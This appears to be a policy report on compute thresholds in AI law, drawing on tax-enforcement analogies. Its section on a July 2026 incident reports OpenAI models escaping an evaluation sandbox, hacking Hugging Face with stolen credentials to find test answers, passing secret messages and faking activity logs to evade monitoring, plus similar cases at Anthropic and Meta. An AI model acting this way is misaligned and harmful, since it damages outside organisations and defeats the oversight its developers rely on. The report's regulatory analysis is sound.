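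All these methods work best when training happens in one place. Suppose each cloud provider warns the authorities when a customer reaches half the European threshold, and a developer spreads a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP evenly over three providers. Each provider sees only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so none gives a warning. An authority could catch this by combining the providers' reports, but the providers would have to identify customers consistently and cooperate across borders. Spreading a run over several sites isn't suspicious in itself; Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023.

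Barnett is more concerned about secret training across many small, unmonitored clusters. For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would know where to look. If training across scattered clusters became practical, he suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could also look for unusual data traffic between sites, though a skilled developer might be able to disguise it. These measures are far more intrusive than an audit, and they suit an international ban on dangerous training better than a law requiring companies to submit safety reports.

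### What tax offices learn from third parties

Tax offices have long compared people's returns with reports from employers and banks. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues had Danish tax officials thoroughly audit a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The audits showed that people evaded tax on about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties had reported, but on about 40 percent of the income that no third party had reported. Some of the gap could reflect differences between wages and self-employment income, and auditors can miss cash. But a gap this large strongly suggests that regulators shouldn't rely on developers to report their own compute if a cloud provider can report it.

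Third-party reports are less useful if taxpayers can change something else on the return. In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied firms in Ecuador that had declared less revenue than third parties had reported. When the tax office notified them of the discrepancy, the firms raised their declared revenue. But they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the tax office collected very little more tax.

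AI developers could do the same with failed experiments. Suppose a cloud bill shows that a developer used 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but not what it used them for. If the developer says that 4 × 10²⁴ of these went on failed experiments, its count falls to 9 × 10²⁴, below the European threshold.

Pakistan's turnover tax solved a similar problem by not letting firms deduct their costs. A regulator could likewise presume that all the computing in a model's development counts, unless records made at the time show otherwise. A rule with no deductions would be easier to check, but it would penalise developers for failed research, so the regulator might have to raise the threshold.

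Cloud providers are also less independent than most employers and banks. Google trains models on its own chips, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. A provider with a stake in its customer has less reason to report that customer's compute accurately. A regulator would therefore need records on the largest developers from companies with less to lose from accurate reporting, such as chip sellers and electricity suppliers.

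## What existing compute rules have caught and missed

Europe's compute rule has applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. In July 2026, AI models escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's servers. This was the first well-documented chance to see how both laws work in practice. California's officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the incident, but two legal scholars think European law required a report.

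### What outsiders can count

It is unclear how many models developers have reported to the European Commission, how many models below 10²⁵ FLOP the Commission has designated as systemic-risk models, and whether any developer has rebutted the presumption. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, without disclosing trade secrets. Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, but this count can't replace the Commission's list because it includes models that nobody offers in Europe and relies partly on estimates.

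Even a complete official list would contain only the models that developers reported and those the Commission found itself. If Epoch AI listed 40 models and the Commission listed 30, the missing ten could be models that developers illegally failed to report, models not for sale in Europe, or mistakes in Epoch AI's estimates.

Rebuttals would be especially useful evidence, because each would give a reason why a model trained with a lot of compute was not dangerous. But a lack of them would be hard to interpret, since it could mean either that the presumption is usually right or that companies find it easier to comply than to argue with the Commission.

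California's law reveals even less about who is covered. Developers need not tell the state when they first train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, but a list of companies with frameworks would not show which ones are covered, because a company can publish one voluntarily and need not say how much compute it used. Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised information each year about the incidents it reviews, which should give the first official count of incidents, though not of models.

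Legislators seem to know little more than the public. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. She also said that no frontier company had met the law's "thresholds" when the legislature passed it. Mission Local takes her to mean the conditions for reporting an incident. If she meant the compute threshold, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 contradicts her. It estimates that the model, released seven months before the governor signed the law, was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

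### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and identified Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, as a possible source of the test answers. They then broke into its servers, partly with stolen credentials.

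The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing, reports that OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July in a break-in at Hugging Face. One of the models was on the market and another was unreleased. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

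Nobody reported a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. But the models had also worked against OpenAI's monitoring. METR, a research nonprofit that OpenAI let investigate, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reports.

### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He could have meant the compute threshold or the definition of a reportable incident. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which concerns the type of incident, not compute.

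SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophe as the law defines it, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

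The first three kinds of incident clearly don't apply. KQED attributes the outcome to the death, injury and catastrophe conditions, and adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That second point is less certain, because the exclusion covers only the fourth kind of incident and OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. If a model faked its activity logs to hide from its developer, that could arguably still qualify if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

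The office may have read the exclusion more broadly or judged that the risk was not high enough. It also gave its view on 10 August, about two weeks before METR published its findings on the logs. Its public statements don't make clear which part of the fourth definition the incident failed to meet.

The compute threshold could also have exempted the incident from reporting. The reporting duty in SB 53 covers incidents that involve a developer's frontier models, so at least one model in the incident must have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI has not published the figure for either model, so whether either passed the threshold is unknown. If neither did, California could not have required a report under SB 53 even if someone had died. There is no sign that officials relied on the threshold, and they had no need to, because the documented reason for their decision is the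 definition of an incident.

An earlier Californian bill supports this reading. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, along with a cost test. But it defined a safety incident more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of serious harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener was running for Congress and is not a neutral source, but if he is right, the same compute threshold could have led to the opposite result under a wider definition.

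The law would probably have missed other incidents for the same reason. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. Meta disclosed a similar case. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents. Anthropic's review also suggests that a developer may not know about its own incidents until it has a reason to look, so the number disclosed is a poor guide to the number that have happened.

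### Why the European answer may differ

Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026) that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under European law, but that future incidents may not be. They note that OpenAI told both the public and the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, about the incident.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's. Besides death and serious harm to health, it includes serious harm to property, with no billion-dollar minimum, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents.

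| Condition | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10²⁶; neither model's figure is public | Presumption above 10²⁵; probably met |
| Stage of development | Excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it | Generally excludes research and testing before release |
| Harm | Death, injury or catastrophe, or deception that raises the risk of catastrophe | Also serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental-rights law |
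| Was the July incident reportable? | No, according to the Office of Emergency Services | Yes, according to Bastians and Herbosch |

Europe's lower threshold of 10²⁵ makes it much easier to tell whether a model meets the compute condition. The two outside estimates for GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, fall on opposite sides of 10²⁶, but both are far above 10²⁵. A regulator can tolerate large errors in such estimates if nearly all the models it worries about are well above its threshold.

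But the AI Act also has a gap, because it generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of the models in July was already on sale, which makes it easier to argue that the Act applied. If the unreleased model alone had escaped, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it did not have to report, although the danger to Hugging Face would have been the same.

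The disclosure also doesn't show that the European duty had an effect. OpenAI told the public too, which no law required, so it might have told the AI Office anyway. A better test would be an incident that a company reported to regulators but would have preferred to keep quiet, though outsiders may never hear about such a case.

### Proposals to widen California's law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

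This would have caught the break-in at Hugging Face. It would probably not have caught another incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model broke through its developer's security but didn't need to break through anyone else's to post to a public site.

OpenAI's request concerns the stage of development and the kind of incident, so a compute line would still determine which models are covered. That line is harder to apply during training. A model that will use 2 × 10²⁶ operations has used only 8 × 10²⁵ when it is 40 percent finished, but it may already be good at hacking. To determine which developers it covers, SB 53 counts the compute they intend to use, and an amended law could do the same for models.

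California's own proposals go further. In November its Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's recommendations. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

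The report also recommends that the state set "baseline standards that all AI companies must follow". If "all" is literal, these standards would apply even to companies whose training runs fall far below 10²⁶ operations, and compute would determine only which companies faced any stricter duties. This would close the gap below the threshold, but it would also bring in thousands of companies that the present law doesn't cover. The legislature would have to decide how demanding a standard can be when it applies to small start-ups as well as to OpenAI.

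None of these recommendations is law yet. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement them. Even for the existing law, SB 53, the implementation guide *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one California still has to make.

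### Is 10²⁵ too low?

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law with a compute threshold one-tenth of California's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the law would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Quartz (2026) reports that covered models would need independent evaluations, and the government could block a deployment that posed a catastrophic risk.

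A draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices leaked in October. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued on 30 November that smaller firms would struggle with costs that rich laboratories could easily absorb. The article puts the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP about a hundred times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP it associates with leading models.

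Sacks would have a good case against a law with only the compute condition. Under the Commission's assumptions, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million H100-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. If compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure, since Sacks gave none), it would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with $20 million a year, but only 1 percent for a company with $500 million.

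The size conditions in the June proposal are meant to prevent exactly this. The table applies them to four invented developers.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | AI revenue | AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with one large model | 2 × 10²⁵ | $20 million | $80 million | No |
| Successful maker of a coding tool | 3 × 10²⁵ | $700 million | $300 million | Yes |
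| New laboratory with rich investors | 5 × 10²⁵ | None | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Technology giant with small models | 5 × 10²⁴ | $2 billion | $3 billion | No |

Sacks's objection about small firms is mostly wrong if the draft bill kept these conditions from the June proposal, and mostly right if someone dropped or weakened them in drafting. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the draft a translation of the June proposal into legislative language. That suggests the draft kept the conditions, but Cimino also said it left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, and he didn't mention company size.

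Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered this kind of criticism in general terms in August. He said that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain level of revenue or spending (Fortune, 2026).

Sacks still has a point with the word "eventually," because companies grow and the conditions are fixed sums of money. A firm with $50 million of AI revenue that doubles every year passes $500 million in a little over three years. The successful coding-tool company in the table might also build on somebody else's model and do its own research far from the frontier. But a company with $700 million in revenue can afford to have its models tested, and there are too few such companies to make up most of Silicon Valley.

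His comparison with the frontier is weaker, because it measures the gap in compute. By McCandlish's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ to match the largest training runs would exclude them.

In 2025, California legislators changed SB 53 in three ways to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. Raising the revenue test protected smaller firms without reducing safety much, as long as the biggest risks came from the biggest firms. Removing the Attorney General's power is harder to defend on those grounds, because it gives small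 firms no protection beyond the revenue test and leaves the state unable to correct the threshold quickly.

### Looking for models just below the lines

If compute rules burden developers as much as Sacks fears, some should be stopping just short of the thresholds. A few models do fall just below the European threshold. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.9 × 10²⁴.

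The AI Act probably did not influence the size of these models. Developers often build models of around 70 billion parameters because they are capable but can still run on a single server, and Meta had already released one in 2023, trained on far less text. Meta also does not seem to have been trying to stay out of the systemic-risk class, since three months after Llama 3 70B it released a model with 405 billion parameters, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

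For most leading models, outsiders can't run this simple check because the developers don't publish parameters or tokens. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to hide almost any bunching. Suppose a developer cuts a planned run from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to stay under the European threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 46 percent chance that the estimate will be above the threshold.

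An economist would look for bunching between 7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. When the developer cuts the run, the chance that the estimate falls in that range rises only from 13 to 14 percent. If a hundred developers did this, the range would contain about one extra model. We therefore could not tell from a smooth distribution in Epoch AI's data whether developers of undisclosed models were avoiding the threshold.

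California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is even harder to study. Epoch AI's list to mid-2025 has only two models above it, which could mean that few companies had used that much compute. The Claude models below the threshold aren't evidence of avoidance either, since smaller models are cheaper to run and so worth building anyway. Anthropic also gains little under the law by keeping most of its models below the threshold, because a single model above it makes the company a frontier developer.

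### Delays and costs

Late releases in Europe would be another sign that the rules were having an effect, but companies delay products there for many reasons. In 2024 Meta did not release its image-processing Llama models in Europe, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, mainly over data protection. It did release the much larger 405-billion-parameter text model there. A compute rule would have given Meta more reason to withhold the larger model, though the AI Act's duties for these models had not yet begun.

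A more convincing test would compare models released by the same company since August 2025. If the company released its smaller models in Europe and America on the same day but held back those above 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe, the compute rule would be a likely cause. Other European laws could still be responsible if the larger models also had new features. The test would also require knowing which models were above the threshold.

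Compliance costs are difficult to measure, even from inside a company, because a company may do much of the same safety work without the law. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models and publishing safety policies before any compute law applied to them. Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million a year on safety evaluations and would have spent $46 million without the law. The law costs it $4 million, plus legal fees and the cost of any delay, but only the $50 million appears in its accounts. The company can quote the whole sum if it opposes regulation, or say the law costs it nothing extra if it wants to look responsible.

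## Designs that make a proxy rule more durable

Lawmakers can repair a compute rule without abandoning it. Tax offices have tried most of the possible repairs, such as adding indicators, updating the figures and reducing the jump in tax at the threshold. Many of these helped, but they also gave taxpayers something new to manipulate.

### Italy's sector studies

In 1998 Italy introduced sector studies (*studi di settore*), which estimated how much a small business ought to be selling. For each trade, the tax agency worked out how much revenue firms normally got from their inputs. In simplified form:

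presumed revenue = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...

Each x is the amount a firm spends on an input, such as goods or wages, and each b is the revenue the agency expects for each euro spent on that input. Suppose the agency expects €1.30 of revenue for each euro spent on goods and €1.60 for each euro spent on wages. A shop that spends €60,000 on goods and €20,000 on wages then has a presumed revenue of €110,000.

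Santoro describes the studies as basically a way of selecting firms to audit. A firm that reported less than its presumed revenue risked an audit, while one that reported at least that much was partly protected. Firms could find out their presumed revenue before they filed.

If the shop really sold €140,000 of goods, its owner could report €110,000 and hide the rest at little risk. The owner could also lower the presumed figure, because the agency relied mainly on self-reported inputs. Leaving €10,000 of goods off the return would cut presumed revenue to €97,000. Declared profit would then fall from €30,000 to €27,000, even though the owner had given up the deduction for those goods.

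Firms responded to the presumed figures. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) used 26.6 million files from 2007 to 2016 and found that firms adjusted to the thresholds above which their audit risk dropped. *Taxpayer behaviour when audit rules are known* (Fiorio, 2011) used data on 23,000 manufacturers in 2005 and found that firms tended to report less when they knew an audit had become less likely. According to *Taxpaying Response of Small Firms to an Increased Probability of Audit*, the tax agency sent letters in 2007 to firms that had filed suspicious reports, threatening them with a much higher chance of a thorough audit if they did so again.

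This doesn't prove that the studies lost money. An owner who would otherwise have reported €90,000 might have reported €110,000 to be safe. The effect on revenue depends on how many firms raised their reports to the presumed figure and how many lowered them.

The studies also couldn't distinguish a dishonest shop from a badly run one, since both reported low sales for their inputs. From the 2018 tax year, Italy replaced them with "reliability indices", according to *Analisi dei dati*. These score taxpayers from 1 to 10 and reward those with high scores. Covino explains in *Gli indici sintetici di affidabilità* that the aim was to encourage voluntary compliance and make the system less punitive. The new method also uses several years of data, and a commission of experts advises on whether each index fits the businesses it covers, according to *Guida agli indici sintetici di affidabilità fiscale*.

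The old problem may be coming back. Sistema Ratio's *Da affidabilità a presunzione*, a newsletter for tax professionals, complains that the agency increasingly uses low scores as a starting point for estimating what people owe. If so, scores meant for selecting cases are becoming evidence against the taxpayer. An AI regulator without enough staff to test every model above a compute threshold could similarly start treating the compute figure as proof of danger.

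### Combining compute with other measures

Adding indicators helps most when someone other than the taxpayer measures them. *The design of presumptive tax regimes in selected countries* (Mas-Montserrat, Colin and Brys, 2024), an OECD study of 20 schemes in 11 countries, gives the example of Argentina's Monotax, which places small businesses in one of eleven categories according to turnover, floor space, electricity use, rent and type of activity. A trader can easily understate turnover, but the electricity company has its own record of the meter readings.

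In AI, the cloud provider's bill could serve the same purpose as the electricity meter. Revenue, user numbers and test results measure different things from compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares four kinds of threshold by when a developer can know the figure, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the developer knows it | Main weakness |
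|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of staff | Before training | Misses small companies with powerful models |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Limited guide to risk; needs frequent updates |
| The model | Score on a hacking test | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not know it |

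The California report recommends choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose, such as company size if the aim is to protect start-ups or test results if the aim is to prevent misuse. It advises against using training compute alone.

Whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or" matters a great deal. California's heavier duties apply only when compute and revenue are both high, while the EU can put a model in its stricter class based on compute or on other grounds. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a compute threshold flags 8 of the dangerous models and 12 harmless ones. Suppose the regulator adds a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's.

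| Rule | Models reviewed | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 20 | 2 | 60 |
| Either test | 32 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Both tests | 8 | 3.6 | 80 |

As before, a review costs 1 and a missed dangerous model costs 20. The figures are averages and exclude the cost of the second test. Reviewing models that fail either test has the lowest cost here because missing a dangerous model costs so much more than a review. But real tests rarely make independent mistakes. If the second test missed the same two dangerous models as the compute threshold, it would add work without improving safety.

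Extra indicators also make a rule harder to follow. Mas-Montserrat and colleagues find that schemes meant to be simple are often quite complex, which can make evasion harder to detect.

### Regulating developers instead of models

A more radical option is for the law to cover companies rather than individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Under their sample wording, only spending on broadly capable models counts, so a bank's spending on fraud detection would not.

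Proponents of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare those companies with banks. It makes sense to regulate drugs one by one, since what a drugmaker does later doesn't usually make a pill that has already left the factory more dangerous. A bank's failings, however, can suddenly make a safe product risky. Similarly, an AI company could let a spy steal a valuable training method or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and a rule about individual models would cover neither problem.

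Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. The weaker model might fall below any compute threshold, but the company could create a serious risk by using the two together.

Regulating companies would also avoid some awkward questions about compute. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to invent a better training method, then uses that method to train a second model with compute below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the second model should be covered under a model-based rule, but under a company-based rule the developer could report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any of its models.

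The obvious way to avoid such a rule is to split the company. Tax offices have long dealt with this. *How to Design a Presumptive Income Tax for Micro and Small Enterprises* (Wen 2023), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) guide, describes rules that add together the receipts of connected people and companies. Colombia's simplified tax excludes companies created by a split in the last five years. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to similar rules in banking and employment law, and expect splitting to be easy to spot among so few AI companies.

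Changing how the company classifies its spending would be harder to spot. An engineer who improves a chatbot could be doing research or ordinary product work, and a company just above $1 billion would have a reason to call it product work.

A more serious problem is that small companies can make dangerous models. The California report cites DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build very influential models, and advises against general measures of company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. On how to regulate models behind the frontier, they write, "we do not have any very good answer".

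Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI writing in a personal capacity, prefer compute for now, combined with other measures. In their feedback on a draft of the California report, they argue that the special risks come from the models themselves, whoever makes them. They also consider compute relatively clear and hard to get around. Training runs often differ by a factor of ten or more, so most developers can tell whether a threshold covers them. Extra inference doesn't remove the advantage of a large training run, because a model with more training compute tends to do better with the same amount of inference.

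A law can combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that it could use compute to identify a developer, then impose duties on the whole company, as California's law already does in part. A trigger based on either compute or spending would also cover a rich company whose leading models used little compute, though a small company with an efficient and dangerous model could still fall below both thresholds.

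### Testing capability directly

Britain eventually taxed the spirit a still produced instead of an estimate of how much it could produce. The equivalent for AI would be to regulate models by what they can do. Capability tests can distinguish between two models trained with the same compute and detect gains from distillation or better data. Arnold and Bernardo consider them a better guide to risk than compute and better suited to future developments.

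But the final results come only after training. By then it is too late to require more care in choosing the training data, and a model may already have done harm inside the company. Tests during training would help. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could test the model at 1.25, 2.5 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that its compute at most doubled between tests. Unfinished models are hard to assess, however, and some abilities may not be clear until training ends.

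A rule based only on test results would also discourage testing. If a developer faces new duties once it discovers that its model can help make a weapon, it has a reason not to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public still depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. If compute is the first-stage filter, developers above the threshold have to test anyway. They could choose easy tests, so an independent party should choose or run them.

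Arnold and Bernardo also suggest exempting a model from some duties if it has not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of use. This could work for common harms such as fraud, but a few months without harm are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, there is a 99.5 percent chance that it will not cause one in the first six months.

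### Updating the threshold

A fixed threshold makes planning easy, but it becomes outdated. Wen points out that even a tax with fixed payments needs regular adjustments for inflation. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have adjusted its cost test for inflation, but Arnold and Bernardo note that its final version had no other mechanism for updating the definition.

Officials may need to change a threshold even if the danger stays the same. Wen gives a formula for the turnover at which firms should move from a simple turnover tax to ordinary income tax. It can be written as:

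Z = K ÷ g

In Wen's illustrative figures, putting one more firm under the ordinary tax adds a fixed cost of about $2,260 to the firm and the tax office combined, and each dollar of turnover taxed that way brings society a net benefit of about 2.8 cents. Dividing the cost by the benefit gives the best turnover threshold, about $80,000. If online filing halved the fixed cost, the threshold should fall to about $40,000. Similarly, cheaper capability tests would justify a lower compute threshold, because the regulator could afford to examine more models.

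Scheduled reviews let officials respond to such changes. Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at predictable intervals by a body with enough expertise, plus extra updates in urgent cases. Companies may worry that officials will gradually extend the law to ordinary chatbots. A purpose clause could prevent this by requiring that updates cover only, for example, the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. The California report goes further and recommends that officials be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold.

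An American federal agency would need clear authority from Congress to do this, because courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses how such doctrines affect definitions of frontier AI. Mas-Montserrat and colleagues warn that frequent rule changes make it harder for taxpayers to comply.

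Lawmakers could avoid repeated decisions by tying the threshold to a formula. Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁷ FLOP and this figure grows fourfold a year. As in an earlier example, a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP at first, and the requirement halves every 8 months. After t years, the two possible thresholds are:

a tenth of the largest run = 10²⁶ × 4ᵗ

compute needed for the danger = 10²⁶ × 2^(−1.5t)

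| Years | Fixed threshold | A tenth of the largest run | Compute needed for the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

Tying the threshold to the frontier raises it, while tying it to a fixed danger lowers it. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the second year would use four times the compute needed for the dangerous capability, but half the fixed threshold and only 3 percent of the threshold tied to the frontier.

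A frontier-based formula depends on figures that leading developers rarely publish. It would also let one company change the threshold for all the others. If a developer trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold would rise tenfold, which could immediately release its competitors from their duties. Using the median of the five largest developers' biggest runs would reduce any one company's influence.

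A danger-based formula needs a measure of algorithmic efficiency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes choosing a set of broad capability tests and lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. If the previous best needed 10²⁶ FLOP and a new model needs 4 × 10²⁵, the regulator would multiply the threshold by 0.4. But a distilled model could make the fall in compute look much larger than it would be for a developer without a teacher model to learn from. Developers can also train models to score well on familiar tests, which would lower the threshold without any change in the danger.

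Eventually a falling threshold covers too many models to examine. In the example, after three years, training a model that poses the danger takes only 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $6 million at the rental price assumed earlier. Lawmakers could use a rising threshold to study new capabilities at the frontier and a separate falling one for a specific danger, but they would need other protections once the danger became cheap to reproduce.

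### Making the jump smaller

Under Colombia's simplified tax, moving into a higher turnover bracket raises the rate on all of a firm's turnover. South Africa applies the higher rate only to turnover above the threshold. Suppose the rate is 1 percent up to a turnover of 1 million and 2 percent above it. The first unit of turnover above 1 million raises the tax bill from 10,000 to just over 20,000 under Colombia's method, but adds only 0.02 under South Africa's.

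AI duties can't increase quite so smoothly, but they can increase in steps. In the earlier example, crossing 10²⁵ FLOP cost $5 million and each extra 10²⁴ FLOP earned $1 million, so some developers gave up as much as a third of their planned compute to stay at the threshold. Suppose the law instead divides the duties into three steps.

| Threshold (FLOP) | New duties | Added cost | Planned runs cut back to the line | Largest cut |
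|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | Notification and basic tests | $1 million | Up to 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | Independent tests | $1.5 million | Up to 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 7% |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | Audits and stricter security | $2.5 million | Up to 4.25 × 10²⁵ | 6% |

The total cost is the same, but developers have much less reason to weaken a model to avoid the next step. But they have more thresholds to track, and the steps need to be far enough apart to allow for errors in measuring compute. With the Commission's 30 percent tolerance, thresholds of 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be almost impossible to tell apart.

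Wen similarly suggests setting different thresholds for different taxes on small businesses, so that a firm doesn't have to start paying ordinary income tax and VAT at once. He still considers a shared threshold a good default because it is simpler. He also warns against trying to eliminate all bunching, since the fixed costs of compliance would cause some even under an ideal policy.

Some countries also delay or phase in the move from simplified to ordinary taxation. France removes businesses from its simplified schemes only if they exceed the income limit for two years in a row. Argentina gives firms that move voluntarily to the ordinary system a VAT reduction that shrinks over three years. In Costa Rica, by contrast, a firm that stops meeting the conditions loses its simplified tax status at the end of the same quarter.

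An AI law could similarly give a new frontier developer a year to arrange its first full audit. It should still require protection against theft and tests for dangerous capabilities from the start, because a model can do harm in its first week.

### Charging for compute or tokens

A levy on compute would replace the jump at the threshold with a charge that rises with every operation. A token levy would charge for the text a model processes or generates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a version of this to Axios in May 2025, in which perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government.

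Most such proposals are meant to raise money, not to make AI safer. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that if AI replaced much human labour, taxes on consumption might at first become the main source of government revenue. If AI systems later used a large share of the economy's resources themselves, governments might have to tax those systems too.

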